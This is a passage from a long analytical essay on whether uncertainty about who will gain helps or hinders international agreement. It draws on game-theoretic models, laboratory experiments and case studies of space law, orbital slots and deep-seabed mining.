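Suppose there are 20 countries, each of which gains 1 by polluting. Each country's pollution does damage of either 0.1 or 0.25 to every country, with equal odds. Members will cut pollution only if each member's cut prevents damage of at least 1 within the coalition, which takes ten members if damage is low and four if it is high. Exactly that many join, because if one left, the rest would stop cutting. Each member's cut produces a net gain for the world of 1 if damage is low and 4 if it is high. If countries learn the damage before deciding whether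 to join, the total gain is therefore 10 or 16, an average of 13. If they never learn it, they act on the average damage of 0.175, form a coalition of six and gain 15 on average. This coalition is smaller than the average of seven with learning, but the average gain is higher because, with learning, the large coalition forms only when each cut does the least good.

In this example, joining first and learning afterwards gives the worst result, an average of 8, because only four countries join and they cut only if damage turns out to be high. So Kolstad and Ulph's finding is no evidence that states should sign before they know who will win. In their model, no country wins or loses relative to the others, and fixing cuts before the damage is known gives better results than signing early and adjusting later.

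Their result also depends on governments being indifferent to risk. Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus (2018), in *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, ran 500,000 simulations of the model. Never learning gave the best result in 87 per cent of them when governments were indifferent to risk, but in only about 2 per cent when governments were very risk-averse. Even with fairly modest risk aversion, learning first was best in 62 per cent of cases. Risk-averse members keep cutting emissions in case damage is high, so a country can leave without the coalition collapsing, and fewer countries join.

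The insurance argument for signing early does not apply here, because countries that all face the same damage have nobody to share the risk with.

### Newer models

*Endogenous learning in international environmental agreements* (André and Finus, 2024) models learning as a result of countries' choices instead of something that simply happens, and considers how research in one country spills over to others. This is more realistic, since governments decide how much to spend on finding out who stands to gain.

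Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politicians who want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to raise consumption while in office. In their model, more countries sign than would without this temptation, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A government may therefore join early to constrain its successors, even if it already knows how its country will fare under the treaty.

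## When does uncertainty block agreement instead?

Economists who study domestic reform have reached almost the opposite conclusion from Kolstad. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, argue that voters can reject a reform that would leave most of them better off because they can't tell which of them it would help. They assume the voters are rational, indifferent to risk, and know exactly how many people will gain.

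### A reform most voters would have liked

In their example, scaled up to 100 voters, a country is considering lower tariffs. Forty voters work in export industries and will certainly gain 20 each. The other sixty work in industries that the tariffs protect. Twenty of them will move into exporting and also gain 20 each, while the remaining forty will lose 20 each. The reform therefore helps 60 people, harms 40 and adds 400 to the country's income.

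If everyone knew how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But suppose the protected workers know only how many of them will gain and how many will lose. Each then has a one-in-three chance of gaining 20 and a two-in-three chance of losing 20, an average loss of about 6.7. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails by 60 votes to 40.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them later regret. Suppose 90 of 100 voters work in protected industries. The reform would give 30 people a gain of 30 each, including the 10 outside those industries, and cost the other 70 about 6.7 each. Protected workers don't know who among them will gain, but each expects to gain about 1.5 on average, so the reform passes unanimously. The 70 who lose can then repeal it at the next vote. A mistaken rejection isn't corrected in this way, because a country that rejects a reform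 never finds out who would have gained. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty about who will gain favours the status quo.

Ciccone (2004), in a comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, replies that repeal is less likely than this suggests, because a reform encourages people to move into the activities it rewards. Those who move will vote to keep the reform, even if they would have rejected it had they known everything at the start.

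Fernandez and Rodrik cite historical cases as support. Authoritarian governments imposed trade reforms on Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' firmest defender. That fits the theory, although the firms that lost most may have closed and so taken no part in the later debate.

### Why the same ignorance helps in one case and hurts in another

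Kolstad's two countries start out identical, so each expects half of the joint gain and both want to sign. In the tariff example, the 40 export workers already know that they will gain. They receive 800 of the benefits, and the other 60 voters face a combined loss of 400. If all 100 voters were equally uncertain, perhaps because they had not yet chosen a career, each would expect to gain 4 and the reform would pass unanimously. Uncertainty does harm here because only some of the voters face it, and the others already hold the best positions.

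The example also depends on majority voting. Once voters know who will win and lose, the reform passes only because the majority can outvote the 40 losers. If each voter had a veto, those 40 would block it, so the reform would fail with or without uncertainty. States negotiating a treaty have something close to a veto, so the example applies less to the negotiations than to domestic approval afterwards, which may require a majority vote in the legislature.

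Partial ignorance can still prevent a treaty even when there is no vote. In Kolstad's model, this happens when one country is known to have much lower costs and so expects to lose. Each state needs a positive expected gain of its own, and uncertainty about the winner provides that only if the states' prospects are similar enough.

Compensation could overcome this obstacle if voters trusted the winners to pay it. In the tariff example, each winner could agree to pay 12, which would provide 18 for each loser. An uncertain voter would then expect to gain about 1.3, and the reform would pass. But afterwards the 60 winners would have both the votes and the motive to stop paying. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that such schemes may fail because voters can foresee this. The insurance argument for early treaties has the same weakness, since it also depends on winners paying losers.

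The fisheries dispute looks like a case of partial ignorance. Governments had agreed to recognise each other's 200-mile zones by 1974. The fishermen in Frank Alcock's study, *Bargaining, Uncertainty, and Property Rights in Fisheries*, then had to divide what their governments had won. They presumably already had boats, gear and home ports, and so some idea of which rules would suit them. Alcock thinks that uncertainty about future roles can also justify leaving rights imprecise. Norway, for example, gave some vessels a maximum quota but guaranteed only part of it, and they competed for the rest. He traces the different systems in Iceland, Norway and Atlantic Canada to differences in political power and structure, so uncertainty was only part of the explanation. His study gives serious reason to worry about domestic bargaining, but it is weak evidence that ignorance prevents agreement between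 states.

Van der Straeten and Yamashita (2025), in *On the veil-of-ignorance principle*, ask what a benevolent planner should tell people before they vote on a reform. In their model, the planner does best by revealing how much the options are worth but not who will gain from them, and full transparency always does worse. In practice it may be hard to publish the value without revealing the winners, since a geological survey that values a gas field usually also locates it.

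### Not knowing how the world works

So far, the parties have agreed about what the deal would achieve. In *Analytic Uncertainty and International Cooperation*, Keisuke Iida (1993) distinguishes uncertainty about other players from uncertainty about how the world works, which he calls analytic uncertainty. For example, two finance ministries might want the same growth and inflation but disagree about whether a joint increase in spending would produce them.

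Frankel (1988), in *Obstacles to International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination*, reports that governments that coordinate while disagreeing about the correct model of the economy may well reduce their own countries' welfare. Even when coordination helps, the gains are usually small compared with what a government could achieve alone with a better model. In a related set of simulations, Frankel found that the likely gains also shrink, and can turn negative, when governments are unsure of the economy's starting position or of how much weight each policy goal deserves. The veil argument assumes a joint gain that the parties can share, but under these kinds of uncertainty they can't be confident that there is one.

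Richard Cooper (1989) similarly concluded in *International Cooperation in Public Health as a Prologue to Macroeconomic Cooperation* that states find it hard to cooperate while they disagree about what will achieve a goal, even if they all share that goal. Delegates met in Paris in 1851 to harmonise quarantine rules for shipping. Conflicting rules and epidemics were both costly, but the meeting, the first of fourteen, produced no widespread commitment, as Gavi's *Cholera and the inequitable origins of public health diplomacy* recounts. Doctors disagreed about whether cholera passed between people or arose from foul air and local filth. If it arose locally, quarantine disrupted trade for nothing. Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1883–84, and governments adopted their first effective convention in 1892.

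This is good evidence that scientific uncertainty can delay agreement for decades. It provides little evidence about the veil, because governments had a fair idea of who would lose from quarantine. Britain had the largest merchant fleet and the most to lose from delays in port, and British officials were prominent among those who doubted that quarantine worked. Some of the scientific disagreement may have been the kind Helm describes, in which a government presents its interests as doubts about the facts.

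### Shared ignorance and private information

The veil argument holds only if nobody knows who will win. A government with private information about its own position can bluff.

If the northern state in the gas-field example has secretly drilled and found the gas, it will refuse an equal split, but it can blame its refusal on another clause. If the northern state is keen to sign, the southern state has reason to suspect that its neighbour drilled and found nothing. The two governments could fail to agree even when neither has drilled, because neither can prove that it doesn't know where the gas is.

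Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, studies one reason to bluff. Deep cooperation often requires changes that are hard to undo, such as closing an industry or giving up the capacity to make certain weapons. These changes weaken a state's outside option, so its partner can later demand better terms. Some states are much more vulnerable to this than others, and each knows only how vulnerable it is itself.

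In a numerical version of the model, deep cooperation is worth 2 in total and shallow cooperation is worth 1. Once two states have made the changes for deep cooperation, a breakdown would leave a secure state with −1 and a vulnerable state with −4. The states then bargain over the gains, and each receives its breakdown payoff plus half of the remaining surplus. When a secure state meets a vulnerable one, that surplus is 2 + 1 + 4 = 7, so the secure state ends up with −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 and the vulnerable state with −4 + 3.5 = −0.5. The vulnerable state would do better under shallow cooperation, which would give each state 0.5.

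If both types were public, the secure state could pay 1.5 in advance and each would end up with 1. But if types are private, a secure state does better by claiming to be vulnerable. The lie earns it an unneeded payment of 1.5 if the other state is secure, and saves it from paying 1.5 if the other state is vulnerable. Since it gains either way, no claim of vulnerability is believable and the compensation scheme fails.

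Suppose three-quarters of states are secure. A vulnerable state that agreed to deep cooperation without knowing its partner's type would lose 0.125 on average, so it insists on shallower cooperation. Talks can still help similar states find each other. But in this example, a vulnerable state has to pay a stronger, secure partner at least 0.125 to accept shallow cooperation, because otherwise the secure state would pretend to be vulnerable, get a deep agreement and exploit it.

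If neither state knew its own type, each would expect to get 1 from deep cooperation, whatever the share of secure states, and both could sign without any payment. The amount at stake and the spread of possible outcomes are the same whether or not the states know their types, so it is each state's knowledge of its own type that blocks agreement.

Urpelainen points to the failed talks on a European fighter aircraft in 1983–85, when France worried that West Germany would learn enough from the project to compete independently in export markets. He also notes that Canada, the partner more anxious about dependence, made most of the concessions in its 1988 trade agreement with the United States. Neither example isolates the effect of private information, since Canada's dependence on the American market was well known.

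He suggests two remedies. A vulnerable state could take an action that a secure state would find too burdensome to imitate, although it is hard to think of many. States could also delegate the policy changes to an international organisation. This would make later renegotiation less of a threat, but only on subjects where states can hand over full control.

### Not knowing where disaster begins

Climate negotiators may agree that warming beyond some threshold would be catastrophic without knowing where that threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found in a laboratory experiment that uncertainty about the threshold's location caused cooperation to collapse, while uncertainty about how much damage a catastrophe would do had no effect on cooperation.

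In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then varied how uncertain the threshold was. They put 500 students into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five conditions. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 in all conditions, so a group that bought only the €0.10 chips would usually fall short. The students announced non-binding pledges, then bought their chips without knowing what the others were buying.

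In theory, the outcome depends on whether a student gains by buying her last expensive chip. Suppose the other nine students have bought enough for the group to be safe if she does her share. The last chip costs her €0.95 after she gets €0.05 back. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 10 chips, that chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to her. In a range of 20 chips, it is worth only €0.75, so she keeps her money. She gains by buying it only if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

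| Threshold | Value of the last chip in avoided losses | Groups that avoided disaster | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | None for certain, 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

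The results closely fit the prediction, with a sharp change between the second and third rows. Even in the widest range, an extra expensive chip was worth €2 to the group, twice its price. The students bought too few because each paid the full price of a chip and received a tenth of the benefit.

Early warning may come too late to fix this. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 participants in groups of six. The groups facing uncertainty began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some learned that it lay between $108 and $132, which encouraged contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. Others were given a range of $84 to $156, which was too wide to help.

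Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did not involve distributional uncertainty. All ten students were in the same position, they all lost the same €15 together, and no discovery could have made one a winner at another's expense. Uncertainty hurt cooperation by making each person's contribution less likely to be decisive. The pledges were also non-binding, so the experiments are better evidence of whether states would keep a promise than of whether they would make one. A treaty that imposed a penalty of more than €0.95 for each missing chip would restore the incentive to buy it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such enforcement, citing the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

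Uncertainty about the total gain is less consistently harmful. It left the number of signatories unchanged in Finus and Pintassilgo's model. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, find that it can raise or lower participation when identical countries are averse to risk. If countries are paying for something useful, such as joint research, each member contributes less to limit its risk, so more members are needed to make the effort worthwhile and participation tends to rise. Participation tends to fall if they are cutting pollution, as it did in Ulph and colleagues' simulations.

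### Why the parties may wait too long

Parties may fail to agree even when uncertainty about the winner makes agreement possible. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg 2024) models two factions, A and B, that must both approve a project. The project costs each faction c and gives only one of them a benefit of 1. The factions could learn which one at any time, and the loser would then block the project forever. They can therefore agree only while the chance that A will benefit is between c and 1 − c.

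Ginzburg assumes that news favourable to faction A tends to arrive sooner, so a long silence is bad news for A and good news for faction B. Faction A wants to approve the project at once. Faction B prefers to wait, but it can't wait so long that A gives up on the project.

One of Ginzburg's numerical examples starts with a 60 per cent chance that A will benefit. If one unit of time is a decade, news takes on average about three and a half months to arrive if A is the winner, and more than three years if B is. Suppose the cost to each faction is 0.25. Immediate approval would give A an expected gain of 0.35 and B one of 0.15. Instead, B holds out for about five and a half months, until the chance that A will benefit has fallen to 25 per cent and A is about to withdraw its support. News arrives before then 54 per cent of the time and prevents approval. The factions' combined expected gain falls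 from 0.50 to 0.22, and all of the 0.22 goes to B.

Raising a project's cost can make approval more likely, because faction B stops waiting when it is about to lose its partner. At a cost of 0.4 each, A would withdraw sooner, so B agrees after only three months and the probability of approval rises from 46 to 62 per cent.

A deadline has the same effect without the waste. If the factions had to approve the 0.25 project immediately or abandon it, both would vote yes and their combined gain would return to 0.50. Faction B would get 0.15 instead of 0.22, so it has a reason to resist the deadline. Ginzburg finds that a compulsory waiting period never helps, but that some deadline raises total welfare whenever the factions would otherwise wait, unless faction A makes up a small share of the committee and the project is expensive.

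Governments would find such a deadline hard to impose on themselves, because they can always extend a conference or call another one. The model also leaves out side-payments. A known winner gains 0.75 and could easily cover the loser's loss of 0.25. But the model explains why states might pass up a real opportunity to agree early, since a government that expects its odds to improve over the next few months has little reason to hurry.

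| What the parties don't know | Effect on agreement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who will gain, when their prospects are similar and all must consent | Helps, but they may wait too long | Each expects a share of the joint gain (Kolstad, Ginzburg) |
| Who will gain, when some already know they will | Can hurt | The rest may expect to lose (Fernandez and Rodrik) |
| How large the total gain is | Mixed | Depends on attitudes to risk and on what they are supplying (Boucher and Bramoullé) |
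| How actions lead to results | Usually hurts | They can't be sure there is a joint gain (Iida, Cooper, Frankel) |
| Where a disaster begins | Hurts unless the range is narrow or there is enforcement | No single contribution seems decisive (Barrett and Dannenberg) |
| What the other side knows about its own position | Hurts | Each has a reason to bluff (Urpelainen) |

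## Did space law come easily only while nobody could profit from space?

The models lead to conflicting conclusions about when to negotiate, so it helps to look at what governments have done. Space law offers the nearest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In January 1967, before anyone had walked on the Moon, 60 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Outer Space Treaty on a single day. In December 1979, after American astronauts had landed on the Moon six times, the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, which dealt with lunar resources, but neither superpower joined it.

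### Ten years to a treaty

Ignorance alone did not make agreement on space easy. The United States first proposed international checks on space objects in early 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite. The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch Sputnik, turned the proposal down, as the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* recounts. Soviet leaders had good reason to think they were about to take the lead, and Washington knew much less about how close they were.

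President Eisenhower suggested in 1960 that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty should apply to space. The Soviet Union insisted that any deal also remove American missile bases abroad, which the Western powers refused. It dropped this condition after the two sides signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. Within weeks the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to ban nuclear weapons from orbit, and in October the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep such weapons out of space. That December the Assembly adopted a declaration of principles containing much of the later treaty, including the rule against claiming territory.

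The last stage was quick. On 7 May 1966 President Johnson called for talks in his *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty* (1966). Four days later his ambassador to the United Nations visited the Soviet mission, according to the *Letter dated 16 June 1966 from the Permanent Representative*. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered the whole of space, and the Americans accepted the wider scope. By December the negotiators had settled the remaining disputes, mostly over access to lunar bases, reporting, and the use of military equipment and personnel.

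Three articles matter most here.

- Article I makes the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". States must carry it out for the benefit of all countries, and every state is free to take part.
- Article II rules out national appropriation of space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claims of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
- Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and from celestial bodies. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes, with no military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres.

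Nobody knew at the time which superpower would land people on the Moon first. The Soviet Union had decided in 1964 to start its own urgent programme, according to a note in NASA's historical documents. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing on the Moon in February 1966, and an American one followed in June. Three Apollo astronauts died in a fire on the evening of the signing ceremony, and a Soviet cosmonaut died in a crash the day before the US Senate approved the treaty.

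Most of the other signatories did not have this uncertainty. Nepal and Sierra Leone, which both ratified in 1967, knew they would not be first to the Moon, so a rule against claiming it could only help them. At most, the two governments that mattered most, the United States and the Soviet Union, were unsure who would get there first.

### What did it settle?

The treaty settled one large question of distribution by establishing that nobody would own the Moon. Either superpower might have won the race and claimed territory, but both agreed in advance not to. The United States won in 1969 and kept its word. Congress declared by law that year that planting the American flag was not a claim of sovereignty. Any party can leave the treaty on a year's notice, but none has.

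This is what the veil argument predicts. But the United States gave up very little by complying, because it had no use for lunar land. An agreement's survival after a winner emerges is strong evidence for the argument only if the winner would have liked to break the agreement.

Shared security interests explain the weapons rules at least as well. By 1963 the United States had said it did not intend to put weapons of mass destruction in space, and it expected its tracking systems to detect any that the Soviet Union launched. Neither side gave up a weapon it badly wanted. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and in November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not breach the treaty. Article IV also does not ban ordinary missiles from passing through space on their way to a target.

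Johnson may also have had a financial motive. An article in The Space Review argues that he wanted the treaty so he could cut space spending to pay for the war in Vietnam, and cites a secret State Department paper from 1966. The treaty would still have been a kind of insurance, because if the winner could not claim territory, coming second would matter less and both sides could spend less on the race. The article also describes the treaty as a private deal with the Kremlin that the UN saw only in its final form, which is hard to reconcile with the drafts of June 1966.

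The treaty settled much less about resources. Article II does not mention minerals, so lawyers still argue over whether mining and selling lunar ice counts as appropriation. States that can mine will quote Article I on the freedom to use space, while those that can't will quote the same article on the benefit of all countries. The superpowers also compromised on private companies. The Soviet Union had originally wanted to exclude them, but Article VI lets them operate if a government authorises and supervises them.

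So the treaty settled who could own territory in space but put off deciding who could profit from the resources there. This roughly fits the pattern in which states agree early because the text is vague. It may also have been the best agreement available, since negotiators in 1967 had little idea what anyone would want to extract.

### An agreement to agree later

The UN space committee's legal subcommittee drafted the Moon Agreement between 1972 and 1979, as Mayer (2022) recounts in *The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later*. It covers the Moon and the other celestial bodies in the solar system. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind", a principle that developing countries were also pushing to apply to the deep seabed. No state, company or person may own the resources while they are in the ground.

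Article 11 leaves each country's share to be settled later. The parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation when it "is about to become feasible". That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for both developing countries and the countries that contributed to exploring the Moon. These two groups would want quite different shares, and the article does not specify how to weigh their claims.

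Article 11 postpones the bargaining until lunar mining is nearly feasible. If the veil argument is right, this is close to the worst timetable, because by then a few countries will have the rockets, robots and survey data, and the rest will know that they don't.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, though. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, Brian Israel (2019) expects that states' interests in a common regime may converge as mining moves from theory towards operation at scale, because states will then have a practical need for rules. Rules written in 1979 for machines that nobody had designed might well have been useless. Israel, a former State Department lawyer, had also been general counsel to the asteroid-mining company Planetary Resources, so he knew the likely miners' perspective.

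Each side's bargaining power in the later talks depends on what happens if they fail. Critics feared that Article 11 implied a moratorium on mining until the regime existed. A moratorium would have put countries that could not mine in a strong position, because the leaders could not have mined without a deal either. American officials maintained that there was no moratorium. On their reading, a leader could start mining without a deal, and the other parties would have little to bargain with.

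American negotiators had accepted the text by consensus, but it soon met opposition in the United States. The L5 Society, a group that supported space colonies, hired a Washington lawyer, Leigh Ratiner, to lobby against it. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, urged the State Department not to sign it, and the United States never did.

This opposition formed when commercial lunar mining was still decades away, and the L5 Society had no mine to protect. That fits the theory that agreement gets harder when somebody organises to object, whether or not the winners are known. But the lobbyists did know which country had reached the Moon, and they could see that mining companies that had already spent money at sea were fighting the same principle there.

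| | Outer Space Treaty | Moon Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | June to December 1966, after a declaration in 1963 | 1972 to 1979 |
| Time from opening for signature to entry into force | Under nine months | Over four and a half years |
| Parties | 118 | 17 in early 2024, after one withdrawal |
| United States, Russia and China | All are parties | None is a party |
| Ownership of territory | Ruled out | Ruled out |
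| Division of resources | Not mentioned | Promised for later |

The encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty* gives the count of 118. Counting from the American proposal of 1957, states took ten years to conclude the Outer Space Treaty and seven to draft the Moon Agreement, so the contrast in drafting time is weaker than it looks. States' willingness to ratify the two treaties differed far more.

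The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, and the first five came from the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria, according to the United Nations' *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* (1979). It had 18 parties by January 2018, and Mayer notes that none of them launched its own astronauts or planned to. Saudi Arabia gave notice of withdrawal in January 2023, six months after joining a rival American-led arrangement, and left the Moon Agreement a year later.

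The veil argument explains why a country would refuse to share the Moon's resources once it knew it was likely to win, but not why so few of the others joined the Moon Agreement. The Soviet Union stayed out even though it had lost the race to land people on the Moon. So did well over a hundred countries that had no prospect of mining the Moon and had the most to gain from sharing. Perhaps they saw no point in joining without the leaders, or thought the subject too remote to bother with.

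Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) think that most criticism of the Moon Agreement is unjustified and that almost all of it is aimed at the common heritage principle. If they are right, states rejected the agreement because of the single article that touched on who would profit. That supports the claim about timing, but it equally supports the simpler claim that dividing things is hard at any time.

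### National laws take over

In 2015 the United States acted alone and passed a law entitling its citizens to own, use and sell any space resources they obtained, subject to the country's international obligations. Brian Israel distinguishes three readings of the Outer Space Treaty. On the first, nobody may use space resources until states agree on rules, perhaps including rules for sharing the benefits. On the second, nobody can own minerals in the ground, but a miner may own what it has removed. On the third and most permissive, states can grant property rights in the ground itself. The American government holds the second view, and no state, as far as Israel knows, accepts the third.

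American officials had already taken the middle view in 1979 and 1980, before companies began to look for investors. The United States seems to have guessed early which rule would suit it. The companies were still a poor guide to who would profit. Planetary Resources, for example, had supported the 2015 law but ran short of money and was sold in 2018.

Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. Luxembourg has no rockets, but it hoped to attract mining companies by offering them a clear legal title, much as it had attracted satellite operators. A small state can therefore also expect to gain from freedom if it can host the firms that use it, which complicates the division between leaders who want freedom and followers who want a share.

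*Can National Laws on Space Resources Serve as Evidence of Customary International Law?* (Ünüvar, 2022) describes a three-step process: a treaty sets out vague principles, national laws give them a specific meaning, and governments then seek international acceptance of that meaning. The Artemis Accords look like an example of the last step. The United States and seven partners signed these non-binding principles in 2020 to accompany NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. The accords also provide for "safety zones", areas around an operation where others should coordinate to avoid harmful interference.

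Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, as Shaw (2026) reports in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*. Neither China nor Russia has signed. The Accords have more than four times as many members as the Moon Agreement, and Australia and the Netherlands belong to both. Many governments have therefore accepted a legal reading that favours miners at a time when the leading space powers are fairly easy to identify. But the text binds nobody and contains no formula for sharing what anyone extracts. Late agreement was easy here because the other countries did not insist on a share and the United States offered them better access to its programme instead.

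The safety zones matter because the best sites are scarce. NASA plans to use water from the lunar south pole for fuel, radiation shielding and life support, according to the book chapter *Space Mining*. If most of the accessible ice lies in a few craters, the first country to operate there could keep others at a distance without claiming the ground. Article II forbids appropriation by use or occupation, but the states would have to decide between themselves where a safety zone ends and occupation begins.

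### The UN talks in late 2026

The Outer Space Treaty's signatories left the division of resources to later negotiations, which are now under way. The UN committee's legal subcommittee set up a working group on space resources in 2021. Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021) quotes the American delegation as seeing "neither a need nor a practical basis" for a comprehensive regime at that stage, but the United States agreed to talk on condition that the work plan was pragmatic.

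The group is drafting non-binding principles. In October 2025 it was still considering a clause, worded almost as in the Artemis Accords, under which extraction would not inherently count as appropriation. The 1967 treaty had left that question open. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists the clause among proposals that had not reached a "common understanding".

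Steven Freeland, one of the three lawyers who had defended the Moon Agreement in 2010, chairs the group. In April 2026 he reported that it was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' transcript *Outer Space*. The group published a consolidated draft in September and held the first of up to six further meetings on the 24th. Governments can still change any of the draft, but Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, sees agreement emerging around some of its wording, since the drafters have selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives.

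The parent committee is doing worse. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee's June session ended without an agreed report or an agenda for 2027. One dispute was over whether documents should use the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected and China and others wanted to keep. The committee decides only by unanimous consent, and it has grown from 28 members in 1966 to 110. Martinez says the larger membership has slowed decisions and weakened their substance. This growth would have made a resource treaty harder to reach even if nobody knew who would mine the Moon.

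The United States, Russia, China and the European Union have all called for more rules, according to *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler 2025). They disagree over which rules, as parties do in the models once they can see which rule favours them. Lawyers also disagree about whether extraction is legal. The International Institute of Space Law sees a consensus emerging that it is allowed (*Space Resources*), while the European Society of International Law calls its legality highly controversial (*Space Mining in Practice*).

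An earlier dispute over satellite images suggests how the resource talks might end. When satellites began photographing the Earth in the 1970s, many countries objected to others collecting valuable information about their territory. The UN committee negotiated for about a decade, and in 1986 the General Assembly unanimously adopted principles on remote sensing. Brian Israel cites this as a successful late agreement on a subject that raised similar conflicts over who would benefit. However, the principles are not binding. They let a state photograph another without its consent, but give the photographed state a right of access to the data on reasonable terms. If the resource talks go the same way, states will agree late, and largely on the terms of the countries that lead in space.

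### Orbital slots

Even in 1967, somebody could profit from one part of space. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and can serve a fixed aerial on the ground. The first commercial communications satellite entered this geostationary orbit in 1965. Satellites that use the same frequencies interfere with one another if they are too close together, so the number of useful positions is limited. The Outer Space Treaty has no rules for dividing these positions.

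The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, took on the job. Its usual procedure protects satellites registered earlier from interference by those registered later. This favoured the few countries that could already launch or buy satellites. By the early 1970s developing countries could see that the best orbital positions might be taken before they were ready to use one.

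In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and several other equatorial countries issued the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. They argued that the Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation did not apply because no treaty defined where outer space begins. Ecuador and Uganda had already ratified the Outer Space Treaty, Colombia and Indonesia had signed but not ratified it, and Kenya did not join until 1984. The space powers rejected the claim, and the equatorial states never managed to enforce it.

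The declaration is a clear case of countries trying to reopen the terms when they saw what they had given away. The equatorial states had always known that the orbit lay above them, but they had since learned how valuable it would be. The case is therefore better evidence about the effect of rising stakes than about the effect of countries finding out who would gain.

The ITU's members then divided part of the resource after the leaders were known, which the veil argument would not lead one to expect. In 1977 they adopted a plan for television broadcasting satellites that assigned positions and channels to countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia, whether or not they had a satellite. A plan for the Americas followed in 1983. At conferences in 1985 and 1988 they guaranteed every country at least one position for ordinary communications in certain frequency bands. These plans are part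 of the ITU's Radio Regulations, which bind its members.

The leaders gave up less than this suggests, because the guaranteed communications positions were in bands that satellite operators had hardly begun to use, and the busiest bands stayed open to whoever registered first. Even so, the latecomers won a legal share of a resource that others were already exploiting. The Moon Agreement's supporters have not achieved this even for a resource that nobody is exploiting.

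The most likely reason is that satellite operators need other countries' cooperation. If a government ignored the ITU and put a satellite close to another on the same frequency, their signals would interfere with each other. Poorer countries could therefore bargain with their cooperation, and going without an agreement was much less attractive to the leading countries. A company mining ice at the lunar south pole would need much less from a country with no spacecraft, so the countries that want a share of lunar resources have less to bargain with.

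## Were the seabed, Antarctica and the Arctic Ocean easier to settle before anyone could exploit them?

Nobody has mined the Moon, so we can't learn from space law how governments negotiate when companies with ships and investors are waiting for the rules. Three places on Earth are closer to that situation. Governments wrote rules for the deep seabed while companies were testing mining equipment there, for Antarctic minerals before anyone had found a deposit worth extracting, and for the central Arctic Ocean before any commercial fleet had fished there.

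### The seabed from 1967 to 1982

In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned the General Assembly that a few advanced countries would soon be able to take the wealth of the ocean floor for themselves. Part of that wealth lay in nodules, potato-sized lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Pardo wanted governments to treat the seabed beyond national limits as the common heritage of mankind and to put an international agency in charge of it. He thought the agency could be earning about $6 billion a year by 1975.

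The Assembly accepted the principle in December 1970, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. Its declaration ruled out national claims to the international seabed and promised a later treaty to share the benefits. The declaration didn't set anyone's share, so the vote is weak evidence that early agreement was easy. A year earlier, the Assembly had asked states not to exploit the seabed until a treaty existed, which would have meant a sacrifice by the likely miners. That resolution passed by only 62 votes to 28, with most of the opposition coming from industrialised countries.

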